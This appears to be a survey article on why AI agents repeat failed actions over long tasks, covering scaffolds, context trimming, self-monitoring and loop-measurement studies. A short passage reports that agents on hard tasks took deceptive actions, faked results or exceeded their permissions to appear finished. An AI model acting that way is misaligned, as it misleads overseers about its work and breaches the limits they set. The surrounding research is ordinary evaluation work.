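# Why AI agents repeat mistakes and ignore feedback during long tasks

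## What a repeated mistake is, and three explanations for it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a command line or a web search, reads the result and chooses what to do next. It stops when it declares the task finished or runs out of time, which can take hundreds of steps. Along the way, an agent sometimes repeats a command that has just failed, requests information it already has, or keeps acting on an assumption that the results have contradicted. This behaviour wastes steps and can keep the agent from finishing the task.

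Researchers have offered three main explanations for repeated mistakes. The first is that a model cannot learn during a task because nothing inside it changes while it works. The second is that the model has evidence of the mistake available but does not check its own progress. The third is that the software around the model removes that evidence before the model can use it. Each explanation calls for a different fix, so it matters which one is right in which cases.

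### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The surrounding software builds a prompt from the instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software runs the command, adds the tool call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool.

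Each prompt therefore contains the entire previous prompt, plus an action and an observation. The model has no other memory of the run, so at step 80 it has access to step 79 only if step 79 is in the prompt. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted psychological tests for language models and had to supply the history of past moves at every turn because the models are stateless.

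The software that puts this text together is the scaffold, which many sources call a harness. It also supplies the tools and controls how much of the history the model receives. This control is necessary because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle in one call, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects. With a 32,000-token window and no trimming, an average of 78.7% of runs across four models overflowed the window and ended early. Every trimming method eliminated the overflows, and on average the methods raised the success rate by 35.7 percentage points. With a 128,000-token window, the gain was only 2.7 points.

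A scaffold can trim the history by dropping the oldest messages, replacing long tool outputs with short stubs, or having the model summarise older history, which is called compaction. The fullest version that Fan and colleagues tested inserts stubs once the history fills 60% of the usable window and starts summarising at 85%. It keeps the task description and at least the last two turns word for word. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. Keeping the originals in storage is a weak safeguard. When Fan and colleagues gave models a tool for recalling what the scaffold had removed, the models never used it in 36 of 64 experimental settings.

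*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's complete history from its visible context. The complete history before step *t*, written *h*, is the task plus every action and observation so far. The model chooses its next action from the visible context, *z*, alone. At the start, *z* equals *h*. Once *z* exceeds its budget, a compressed version replaces it and becomes the only record of the past for later decisions and summaries. A fact left out of the first summary will also be missing from the next, unless the agent finds it again.

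### Three kinds of repeated mistake

The simplest kind of repeated mistake is taking the same action again. Suppose an agent runs a program's tests and gets a message that a library is missing. It then runs the same tests again without installing the library and gets the same message.

An agent can also retry a failed approach with small variations. Suppose it wants a file from a server that refuses every request without a password. It changes a capital letter in the address, then the download program, then the waiting time. Each command is different, but they all fail because they lack the password. Psychologists call this perseveration, and its classic measure is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. A person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies, and the rule changes without notice. Haznitrama and colleagues count a response as perseverative when it follows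 a rule that feedback has already excluded since the last change. Because the cards differ from turn to turn, a response can be perseverative without repeating an earlier move.

A false belief is harder to spot. An agent might prepare invoices on the assumption that a database stores prices in euros, and carry on after a query returns a column headed "price in cents". Every invoice then comes out a hundred times too high. Each action is new, and each would be correct if the assumption were true. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) gives a recorded example from a simulated household. An agent receives an observation that lists a knife on the table, then reasons that it still needs to find a knife and goes to search for one.

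Scaffolds can catch the first of these with a simple check. Fan and colleagues' scaffold compares the name and arguments of successive tool calls, issues a reminder after five identical calls in a row, and ends the run after eight identical calls that fail. It would stop the agent with the missing library. The agent at the password-protected server would reset the count with every small change, and the agent with the invoices would never trigger the check.

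Repeating an action is often correct. An agent that has started a long job has to check more than once whether it has finished, and a request over an unreliable network may fail twice and then succeed. Partly for this reason, studies count loops in different ways. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a repeated call as a loop only when it returns the same observation as before, so a retry that succeeds is not counted. However, this rule would still count an agent that correctly checks on a job twice and gets "still running" both times.

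Whether a repeat is a mistake also depends on what was in the model's context at the time. If the scaffold has removed a file's contents from the context, the agent is right to open the file again, even if this looks like a mistake in the complete log.

### Fixed weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine what text it produces in response to a given text. They ordinarily stay the same throughout a run. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents with frozen weights, describes the usual situation, in which an agent has only its tools and the conversation while a task runs. The feedback that the study's system learns from arrives after the task is over. After ten failed attempts, a model has a longer text to read, but its weights have not changed as a person's habits would have.

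The strongest version of this explanation is that reading is a poor substitute for learning. Text in the context can supply facts, but the tendencies instilled by training are as strong at step 300 as at step 1, and the evidence has to overcome them again each time. The text also becomes harder to use as it grows. Anthropic says that models generally recall information less accurately as the number of tokens rises. A larger memory postpones the problem. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that once the context and any external memory reach their limits, the agent has to rely on the model itself.

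The card-sorting results count against the broadest version of this claim. On the text versions of the test, the best models that Haznitrama and colleagues evaluated matched or exceeded the human range. With fixed weights, they inferred a hidden rule from feedback and abandoned it when the rule changed. But those games had three or four possible rules and ended after at most 96 guesses, so the explanation remains plausible for longer, less structured tasks.

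### Missing self-monitoring

Psychologists use the word metacognition for a loop of monitoring and control. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a system assesses some aspect of its own work, such as its progress on part of a task, and uses that to decide whether to change strategy, ask for help or stop. The self-monitoring explanation holds that agents lack this loop or run it too rarely. On this account, the model has all the evidence in its context and could interpret it, but nothing prompts it to, so it produces the next plausible action.

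The best support comes from experiments by Wang and colleagues. They collected 100 cases in which trained agents had ignored a new observation, and tracked the agents' beliefs by adding a yes-or-no question to the history and comparing the model's scores for the two answers. Before acting, the agents favored neither answer. After acting but before seeing the result, they held a strong, incorrect belief about the outcome. The result shifted that belief only slightly, and it remained incorrect. When the researchers added a true description of the situation to the history, the beliefs became correct and the agents completed more tasks.

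With that added description, the agent didn't have to notice the error itself, so the result shows that the rest of its reasoning was sound, but not that it could have caught the error alone. Wang and colleagues also tested this more directly by having the agent predict the outcome of its action, compare the prediction with the observation and rewrite its beliefs. With DeepSeek V3.2, this raised success rates by 0.7 to 8.0 percentage points across three simulated environments. For agents that already wrote out their reasoning before each action, the gain was at most 3.1 points.

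### Evidence that the scaffold has removed

The scaffold explanation is that the model acts reasonably given the text it receives, but the scaffold has left the earlier failure out of that text. *T1* (2026) describes an example from a project that trained agents to work at a command line. In one training campaign, the requested length of the summaries did not fit the context budget, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The scaffold used a short fragment of the history instead. Agents then repeated work they had completed, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Someone who saw only the longer runs could have mistaken this for a flaw in the model.

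OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument. The benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions. Its standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest actions as the history grew. OpenAI attributes much of its model's apparent confusion to those two settings.

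Less drastic trimming also has an effect. Min and colleagues stopped runs at 590 points where compaction occurred, restored the same environment state, and let the agent continue from either the raw recent history or the summary. In the first action after the break, agents with the summary produced about 0.11 more blocked or erroneous actions per run than agents with the raw history. They also repeated more of their earlier calls, especially from the second action on. The agents worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications where they could look up almost anything again, so permanent loss of information cannot fully explain the difference. Min and colleagues could not fully separate errors caused by facts missing from the summary from errors where the agent failed to use facts the summary kept. Failing to use those facts would be a problem of self-monitoring as much as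 of the scaffold.

### What each explanation predicts

Three changes to an agent's situation should help to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | Restoring the full record | Instructing the agent to check itself | Using a stronger model in the same scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Partial help: facts return, habits stay | Little lasting effect | Fewer repeats on familiar kinds of task, the old trouble on unfamiliar ones |
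| Missing self-monitoring | Little effect, since the evidence was already in view | Repeats fall | Repeats fall if the model checks itself unprompted |
| Evidence removed by the scaffold | Repeats fall sharply | Little effect, since there is nothing to check against | Little effect while the evidence stays hidden |

Researchers can also test the fixed-weights explanation separately, by updating the weights during the task and checking whether the repetition stops.

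In practice the results are harder to interpret than the table suggests, because restoring a record can do harm. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (individual weights). It compared the probability of a failed call before the attempt with its probability after the call and its error message were added to the history. Among four candidate calls, the chance of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the rise remained when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, and the presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls did not reduce repetition. Deleting the failed attempt was worse and multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because a model that always picks its most probable output will answer the same text with the same call. A short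 description of the failure, without the call itself, removed 76% of the effect. These models are far smaller than the ones companies deploy as agents, and the larger model in each family showed a weaker effect, so the numbers may not carry over. Still, the results show that "the full record" can mean different things, and that its wording affected how often these models repeated a failed call.

An instruction to check progress can fail because the agent does not notice a problem, or because it notices and carries on anyway. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) calls the second case monitoring without control, and points out that the usual techniques of reflection and retrying correct a single answer but do not regulate the run as a whole. So if the instruction does not help in a study, this does not refute the self-monitoring explanation unless researchers also examined how the agent responded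 to its own assessment.

Trying a stronger model is probably the least informative of the three tests, because a stronger model may read long texts better, check itself more often and recover lost facts faster, all at once.

More than one explanation can also apply to the same run. Suppose compaction removes the record of a failed command. The agent runs the command again, reads the same error, and then tries a third time with the error still in its context. The scaffold explanation can account for the second attempt, but the third needs one of the other explanations. If a study restored the record, some repeats would disappear and others would remain.

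## Failed runs read by hand, from GPT-4 to current models

Researchers have read failed runs from several generations of models to find out how often repetition ruins a task. The share of failures they attributed to repetition fell sharply between late 2023 and late 2024. It is harder to tell whether that share has kept falling, because later researchers used different tasks and labels.

### Early agents

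*AgentBench* (2023), one of the first broad tests of language models as agents, tested 27 models on eight kinds of task, including database queries, online shopping and errands in a simulated household. Runs most often went unfinished because the agent reached the limit on turns, which ended 24.9% of runs by commercial models and 36.9% of runs by open-weight models.

The researchers later examined the runs in which agents ran out of turns. They compared each agent's last ten responses with one another, using a score for shared wording that gives identical texts a 1. In more than 90% of these runs, at least two of the responses scored 0.8 or higher against each other. They concluded that repetition was the main reason agents ran out of turns.

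The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. An agent that searches cabinet 3 and then cabinet 4 may write nearly the same sentence twice while making progress. The figure covers only runs that hit the limit, so it does not show how much less repetition the successful runs contained. Repetition can also be a symptom of another difficulty, because an agent that cannot work out how to proceed tends to repeat itself.

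The measurement does help with one of the three explanations. AgentBench's scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 3,500 tokens, which could have hidden earlier failures from the model. AgentBench therefore counted only responses from before the scaffold dropped anything, so the models were repeating themselves even with their whole history available.

In one run recorded in *AgentBench*, GPT-3.5 had to put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. It opened cabinet 1, found only a cloth and closed the cabinet. It then tried to examine cabinet 2 without first going to it, and the environment returned a message that cabinet 1 was closed. GPT-3.5 wrote an apology, went back to examining cabinet 1, opened it and found the cloth again. It opened that cabinet five times. GPT-4 did the same task by going to each cabinet in turn. It decided that the room contained no soap and tried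 to report failure, but the environment returned a message that nothing had happened. GPT-4 then looked again and found the soap on the countertop.

The reply that GPT-3.5 kept receiving was true but did not identify the mistake. Even in 2023, feedback that located the mistake could produce better behaviour. In another recorded run, a database rejected two queries from Claude 2, each time quoting the text where the problem began. Claude 2 corrected the column name, then the table name, and the third query ran.

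### GPT-4 and o1

The clearest comparison between generations comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) sampled 31 failed runs by GPT-4 1106, a version from November 2023, and 32 by o1, an early reasoning model. A reasoning model is trained to write out private reasoning before it answers or acts. The researchers gave each run exactly one label.

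| Label | When it applied | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | The agent continued behaviour that made no progress, such as running a command that kept producing an error, without trying other approaches | 12 | 2 |
| Premature task abandonment | The agent stopped partway and submitted a nonsensical answer, or submitted a solution without checking it | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect mental math or reasoning | A wrong calculation or logical step at a crucial point caused the failure | 6 | 7 |
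| Poor planning or tool choice | The plan was unworkable in itself, or the chosen tools could not carry it out | 4 | 6 |
| Other | | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 31 | 32 |

Repetition fell from 39% of failures to 6%. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference this large. There were 14 repetition failures among the 63 runs. If the model made no difference, each possible way of dividing those 14 between the two groups would have a known probability, and the probability that 12 or more would land among GPT-4's 31 runs is

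P = [C(31,12)·C(32,2) + C(31,13)·C(32,1) + C(31,14)·C(32,0)] / C(63,14) ≈ 0.002,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Including equally unlikely divisions in the other direction raises this only to 0.0024, or about 1 in 420. The same calculation for premature abandonment gives 0.07, so the rise from 8 to 16 could more easily be an accident of sampling.

The size of the fall is much less certain than its direction. With samples this small, the 95% range for GPT-4's true share is about 24% to 56%, and the range for o1 is about 2% to 20%. The calculation treats every run as independent, but METR ran each agent about eight times on each task, so some of the sampled failures may be attempts at the same task. That would make the evidence weaker than the same number of independent runs would provide.

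The two groups of failures also came from different tasks, with o1's coming from harder ones because it completed more tasks than GPT-4. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Harder tasks may produce more errors and more chances to get stuck, in which case the table understates the improvement. But an agent can also fail a hard task without seeing an error message, for example when a wrong answer looks right. That would leave fewer failed commands to repeat, and the table would overstate the improvement.

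A more serious problem for the comparison is that GPT-4 and o1 ran on different scaffolds. GPT-4 ran on METR's basic scaffold, in which the model proposes one command and the scaffold runs it. METR moved o1 to a scaffold called Triframe because o1 seemed to have trouble using tools and responding to feedback from its environment. At each step, Triframe has the model write a plan, then three commands based on the plan and three that don't use it. The model scores each of the six commands twice, on a scale from −2 to 2, and Triframe runs the command with the highest average.

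This procedure would probably reduce repetition in any model, because it produces alternatives to a failed command and lets the model reject that command before running it. If Triframe caused much of the fall from 12 to 2, the table would be evidence that added self-monitoring prevents repetition, and weaker evidence that models had improved. Running GPT-4 on Triframe would have separated the two effects.

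Kwa and colleagues describe two runs in which agents had the same task, debugging a small amount of Python code, and the same basic scaffold. GPT-4 Turbo, in its April 2024 version, introduced a syntax error with a misplaced backslash, made many attempts to fix it and gave up. A later model, the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, put code in the wrong place, then tried several times to repair the file with a command-line editing tool and created new errors. Eventually it abandoned that method and rewrote the whole file. The researchers chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs cannot show how often such failures occur. Both models repeated a method that was not working, which suggests that the newer model's advantage lay in changing its approach after several failures.

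Contractors for METR also read all the runs by every model on five groups of tasks, and those runs showed the same improvement, beginning with GPT-4o. But the best models of the time still repeated themselves in a milder way. In one security exercise, agents had to open a file without knowing its encoding, the scheme that converts bytes into characters. They guessed one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that would have identified the right one. Because the guesses differ and one of them may work, such a run would not necessarily count as repeating a failed action, even though the agent ignored a quicker way to the answer.

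### Whether giving up replaced repetition

o1 may have quit where GPT-4 would have carried on. In METR's table, repetition and abandonment together account for 20 of GPT-4's 31 failures and 18 of o1's 32, nearly the same share.

Part of this is arithmetic, because each run has only one label, so when one label's share of failures falls, the combined share of the others must rise. Leaving out the repetition failures, GPT-4 abandoned 8 of the remaining 19 runs (42%) and o1 abandoned 16 of 30 (53%). At GPT-4's rate, o1 would have abandoned about 13 runs instead of 16, a difference well within chance. The table therefore gives little reason to think that o1 was especially prone to giving up.

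In an individual run, o1 may have met the same obstacles as GPT-4, recognised that it was stuck and submitted whatever it had. It would then be better at noticing failure but not at overcoming it. Or o1 may never have been stuck, and submitted early because it did not check its work. The label's definition fits the second possibility better, since Kwa and colleagues say that these failures often came from agents submitting before they had looked at all the code or information they needed. Submitting an unchecked answer is also a failure of self-monitoring, so agents could repeat themselves less without having become much better at judging their own progress.

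Giving each run a single label can also hide a connection between the two behaviours. In its debugging run, GPT-4 Turbo made a long series of failed repairs and then gave up. A reader who can assign only one label has to decide which of the two caused the failure.

### Gemini 3 Pro on tasks with hidden rules

In *OdysseyArena*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) analysed 47 failed runs by Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which had the highest success rate of the more than 15 models they tested. Their tasks require an agent to discover rules by experiment. In one, the agent must switch on every light in a set, but each light responds only when certain other lights are on or off. In another, it must install a working combination of software packages, and installing one package may change or remove another.

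The researchers could give a run more than one label, and they assigned 80 labels across the 47 runs. In 38 runs, the agent settled on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives. In 27, it had collected the relevant evidence but failed to use it later. In 13, it repeated invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. The agent was unable to plan in only two runs.

Thirteen of 47 is 28%, which lies between METR's figures for GPT-4 and o1. The figures aren't directly comparable, so this doesn't show that the problem has partly returned. METR counted failures caused by repetition, while OdysseyArena counted runs in which repetition occurred. If an agent ran the same broken command ten times, recovered and then failed because of a calculation error, METR would have classed the failure as a reasoning error. The tasks also differ. An agent that has to find hidden rules by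 trial and error will make many invalid moves, and in the lights task the message after a failed move doesn't explain what was wrong. The 13 runs do show that a leading model of a later generation still repeated actions after clear signs that they had failed.

Xu and colleagues found this repetition mainly in tasks where the agent chooses from separate actions, as with the lights and the packages. In both tasks, the scaffold showed the model all its earlier actions and the responses to them, but left out the model's written reasoning from those steps. The model could see that a light had failed to respond at step 30, but not which rule it had been testing. The missing reasoning may therefore have contributed to some of the 13 cases, and to the 27 cases in which the agent did not use its evidence.

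A false belief could also lead an agent to repeat an action. Xu and colleagues give the example of a light that works only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. If the agent turns on light 2 and the target light then works, it may conclude that only light 2 matters. Later, with light 1 on, the same action will fail, but trying again is reasonable because the action should work under the agent's mistaken rule. When the researchers stated the rules in advance, Gemini solved all the lights tasks, compared with 44% when it had to discover the rules. This suggests that much of the difficulty was in working out the rules, and that the model could act well once it knew them.

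The researchers also varied how much history the model could see in the package task. Gemini succeeded in 65.8% of runs with 200 turns of history, 70.0% with 150, 76.7% with 100 and 70.8% with 50. The researchers concluded that the model could not reason well over the longest histories. The evidence for this is weak, because the package task allows at most 120 steps. If a turn is one step, the two longest settings gave the model the same text, and the difference of about four points between them is noise. The success rate with 100 turns was 6.7 points higher than with 150 and 10.9 points higher than with 200. The openly available model gpt-oss-120b also did best with 100 turns, which makes a real effect of history length somewhat more plausible.

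### Models from 2026

Work on models released in 2026 indirectly supports a decline. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, summarises an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, in cases where progress is easy to verify. In one set of tasks, agents recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. An agent that stayed stuck on one syntax error, as GPT-4 Turbo did, could not finish such a project.

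This is evidence that current agents usually escape from repetition on these tasks, but it doesn't show how often they start repeating themselves. The progress report does not count repeated actions, and an agent with a large enough budget can waste many steps and still succeed. The tasks also favour agents because progress is easy to verify, so an agent can learn quickly that an approach has failed. METR found significantly weaker performance on challenges that required strategic judgment. The 2025 study likewise found that every model it tested often struggled to tell whether its solution was correct when feedback was unclear.

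The 2026 reports give more attention to cheating, a different response to difficulty. METR found that on hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive actions or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same type of scaffold. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that in its system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and fabrication.

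Cheating makes it harder to compare failures across generations of models. If an agent that cannot solve a task fakes the result and the automatic check accepts it, the run counts as a success, so the people reading failed runs never see it. If the check rejects the fake, the run doesn't clearly fit any of the labels METR used in 2025, though a reader using them might well have called it premature abandonment.

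## How often seventeen models loop in simple environments

Failures are hard to compare across studies when each team of readers uses its own labels. A program can compare models directly by applying one definition of a loop to every run. TIDE (Test-time Improvement Diagnostic Evaluation), a set of measurements published in February 2026, does this for 17 models in five simple environments. The models range from small open ones with 4 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all are older than the current generation.

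### Counting loops

TIDE treats a run as a path through states. A state is the situation the environment presents at one moment, such as the positions of all the blocks on a table. Each action leads to another state or leaves the agent in the same one. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the agent to a state it has already been in, with no smaller cycle inside it. A loop occurs when the agent immediately repeats a cycle. The first pass doesn't count as a loop because returning to an earlier state can be sensible, for example after a dead end.

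The loop ratio (LR) is the share of all steps that agents spend repeating cycles:

LR = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N),

where T_k is the number of steps in run k and L_k is the number of those steps that belong to loops.

Suppose an agent on a grid takes ten steps. It moves right, then left to its starting square, and repeats both moves. It then tries to move up three times, but a wall blocks it each time. Finally, it moves down once and right twice to reach the goal. The second right-left pair repeats the first cycle, so it counts as two repeated steps. The first bump into the wall is a one-step cycle, and the next two bumps repeat it, adding two more. The loop ratio is (2 + 2) / 10, or 40%.

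The pseudocode published with TIDE, taken literally, would give this run a ratio of only 20%. It only counts a repeat that begins where the most recently completed cycle ended. When an agent moves back and forth, every step completes another, overlapping cycle, so no repeat meets this condition. If the researchers' program works the same way, their ratios include only repeated actions that left the state unchanged, and the true share of looping is higher.

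### The five environments

| Environment | What the agent does | Tasks | Steps scored | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | Rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time | 100 | 20 | Everything |
| FrozenLake | Crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding holes | 100 | 30 | Everything |
| Sudoku | Fills in a number grid | 100 | 20 | Everything |
| AlfWorld | Finds and uses objects in a simulated household | 140 | 60 | Its current surroundings |
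| WebShop | Finds and buys a product that fits a description | 500 | 15 | The current page |

In the three puzzles, the agent can choose a good move from the current state alone, but in AlfWorld and WebShop it has to remember what it found earlier. TIDE's standard prompt includes all the earlier states and actions, along with the model's written reasoning, so loops in these runs cannot be the result of a scaffold hiding this history from the model.

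To measure performance, TIDE uses a score that rewards speed as well as success. If P_t is the share of tasks solved within t steps, and t_max is the number of steps scored, the score is the area under the curve of P_t:

AUV = (1 / t_max) × Σ (P_t + P_{t+1}) / 2, summed from t = 0 to t_max − 1.

The results below give the "area under variation" score on a scale of 0 to 100. Even a perfect agent scores below 100, because every task takes several steps. gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every BlocksWorld task and scored 73.7 and 75.2, respectively.

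### Model size and reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had loop ratios near zero in all five environments. The researchers conclude that very large models are a robust baseline, which suggests that looping declines with size. Results for the smaller Qwen models are less consistent:

| Environment | Model | Loop ratio | AUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 36.7% | 9.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 5.7% | 13.7 |
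| FrozenLake | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 46.1 |
| FrozenLake | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 49.0 |
| BlocksWorld | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 15.8% | 30.8 |
| BlocksWorld | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 28.5% | 47.9 |

The larger model looped far less in WebShop but slightly more in FrozenLake. The FrozenLake difference could be chance, since the test had only 100 tasks and a few stuck runs can contribute many looped steps. Still, the FrozenLake results show no sign of the improvement seen in WebShop. "Larger" is also ambiguous here, because Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model uses. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ from the small models in training as well as size, so their low ratios can't be attributed to size alone.

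Reasoning did not reliably reduce looping. In BlocksWorld, Qwen3-4B looped nearly twice as much when it reasoned before acting, although reasoning also raised its score by 17 points. Reasoning seems to have helped it find good moves on many tasks but not escape loops on the tasks where it was stuck. The much larger reasoning model gpt-oss-120b still looped in two of the five environments.

A model can loop often and still do well, partly because the ratio pools steps from all runs. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct solved 61% of the FrozenLake tasks while spending 37.7% of its steps in loops. Its score implies that its successful runs averaged about six steps. If each failed run lasted 30 steps, the failed runs supplied three-quarters of all the steps. Loops could then have taken up half the steps in failed runs and none in successful ones. A high ratio can therefore mean that a model gets badly stuck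 on a minority of tasks.

### Why avoiding loops is not enough

An agent that spends a third of a 15-step WebShop run in loops has ten steps left to search, compare products and buy one. An agent therefore cannot approach the best scores if it loops on many tasks.

An agent that rarely loops can still fail, because it can make a different useless move at every step. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct rarely looped in WebShop but scored 13.7, about half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27.1. An agent acting on a false theory may also never return to an earlier state.

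TIDE's analysis of agents that operate computers and phones through screenshots gives clearer examples. In OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a loop ratio of 1.4% and scored 8.4, while a system that combined GPT-4o with a smaller model for locating items on the screen had a ratio of 36.8% and scored 15.8. On Android phone tasks, the best of the four models tested looped in 32.6% of its steps. These figures weaken the claim that an agent must loop rarely to score well, at least outside the simple environments. Some of the looping may be measurement error, though, because the program treats two nearly identical screenshots as the same state and could miss a small but important change, such as a newly ticked box.

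For a given model, runs with loops usually went worse than runs without them. UI-TARS-72B-DPO, a model trained to operate screens, scored 26.3 on OSWorld runs without loops and 5.3 on runs with them. About half of its looped actions were clicks, and the researchers suspect it kept missing the right spot on the screen. A difficult screen could have caused both the loop and the failure.

### Newer models on harder tasks

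In *OdysseyArena*, Xu and colleagues applied a simpler loop ratio to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5. They counted an action only if the agent repeated it immediately in the same state and made no progress. In the tasks with hidden rules for lights and software packages, models with higher ratios had lower success rates.

Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*, tested how often agents loop in easy and hard games. An agent starts on one Wikipedia page and must reach another by following links, within 30 steps. The shortest route is three or four links in easy games and seven or eight in hard ones. Gemini 3 looped in 13% of easy games and still won 62% of those. It looped in 86% of hard games and won only 10% of those. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games.

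These percentages are not comparable with TIDE's. Ziomek and colleagues count a game as containing a loop if the agent visits any page more than once, even if it had good reason to go back. They also report shares of games, whereas TIDE reports shares of steps. Still, the rise from 13% to 86% within one model shows that a model with a low rate on easy tasks can have a high rate on hard ones. TIDE's near-zero ratios may be partly due to the best models seldom getting into difficulty in its environments.

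Gemini 3 succeeded in every hard game it played without a loop. The rules partly explain this pattern, so it is limited evidence that loops cause failure. A failed game always lasts the full 30 steps, which gives the agent many chances to revisit a page, while a successful game can end after eight. The prompt listed every page the agent had visited, in order, so a hidden route can't explain the revisits. But as in *OdysseyArena*, the prompt left out the agent's reasoning from earlier steps.

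### Removing the history

To find out how much agents gain from their history, the TIDE researchers ran each model again with only the current state in its prompt. The memory index (MI) is the difference between the two scores:

MI = AUV with history − AUV with the current state only.

In AlfWorld, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 38.3 with history and zero without it, which makes sense because the agent has to remember which cupboards it has searched. Most of the benefit came from the last five steps of history.

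History helped most models in the puzzles too, but removing it sometimes raised scores. Phi-4-reasoning gained the most, scoring 48.8 in FrozenLake with history and 70.7 without it. The index was negative in 11 of the 51 combinations of model and puzzle, and in seven of those the loss from keeping the history was under 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with 100 tasks. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that history often does harm in tasks of this kind because some models treat it as noise.

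Shortening the history did not solve the problem. When four small models summarised their past steps, scores fell in 19 of 20 combinations of model and environment. Writing a good summary may have been too hard for models of this size.

The memory index measures performance, so it does not show whether the history made agents loop. In Gumaan's tool-calling experiments, deleting a failed call led to more exact repeats. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (Gumaan, 2026) found the same result for board games and puzzles. Unlike the models in Gumaan's experiments, the models in TIDE chose their actions with some randomness, so they could try something new even when the state had not changed.

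### Whether confidence causes loops

The TIDE researchers also measured how certain models were about their actions, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the probability the model gives to action a. Entropy is low when one action has almost all the probability. On average it was much lower for actions inside loops than for other actions, and the researchers conclude that most loops come from overconfidence.

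Mathematically, a model that does not learn from feedback should repeat itself more when it is more confident. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) considers such a model, which chooses from the same probabilities each time. The chance that two of its choices match is Σ p(a)², where p(a) is the probability of action a. With two equally likely actions, the chance is 50%. If one of the two has a probability of 0.9, the chance rises to 82%.

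Repetition can also make a model more confident. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested models with histories that repeated the same action up to 100 times. The models tended to choose whichever action was most frequent in the history, even when it brought a low reward. Training reduced this tendency in a model with 2 billion parameters, but its entropy still dropped sharply when the history contained many repetitions. A model could therefore start repeating an action for some other reason and then become confident because of the repetition.

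TIDE's averages cannot separate these possibilities because they combine actions from the beginning of a loop with actions from much later in it. Measuring entropy just before the first repeat would be more informative. If entropy was already low at that point, overconfidence could have started the loop. If it fell only as the repeats accumulated, the history is the more likely cause.

### The lockbox and false feedback

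*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, May 2026) changed what agents saw and measured how this affected their loops. The agents had to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. Each part has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. An agent has up to 20 actions to work out these dependencies and move the part that opens the box.

With a real robot arm, OpenAI's o1 solved eight of ten trials whether it received camera images, images with depth information or an exact description of every part's position. It reached that success rate after 11 steps with ordinary images and 15 with the exact description, even though it misjudged the outcome of about 22% of its actions with images and only about 5% with the description.

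Zenkri and Brock suspected that the errors were helping. They gave GPT-4o a simulated lockbox and, after a randomly chosen share of its actions, reported the opposite of what had happened. With accurate reports, GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded in roughly two-thirds of trials, about 2.85 times as often. Its performance worsened again when the share of false reports rose above 40%.

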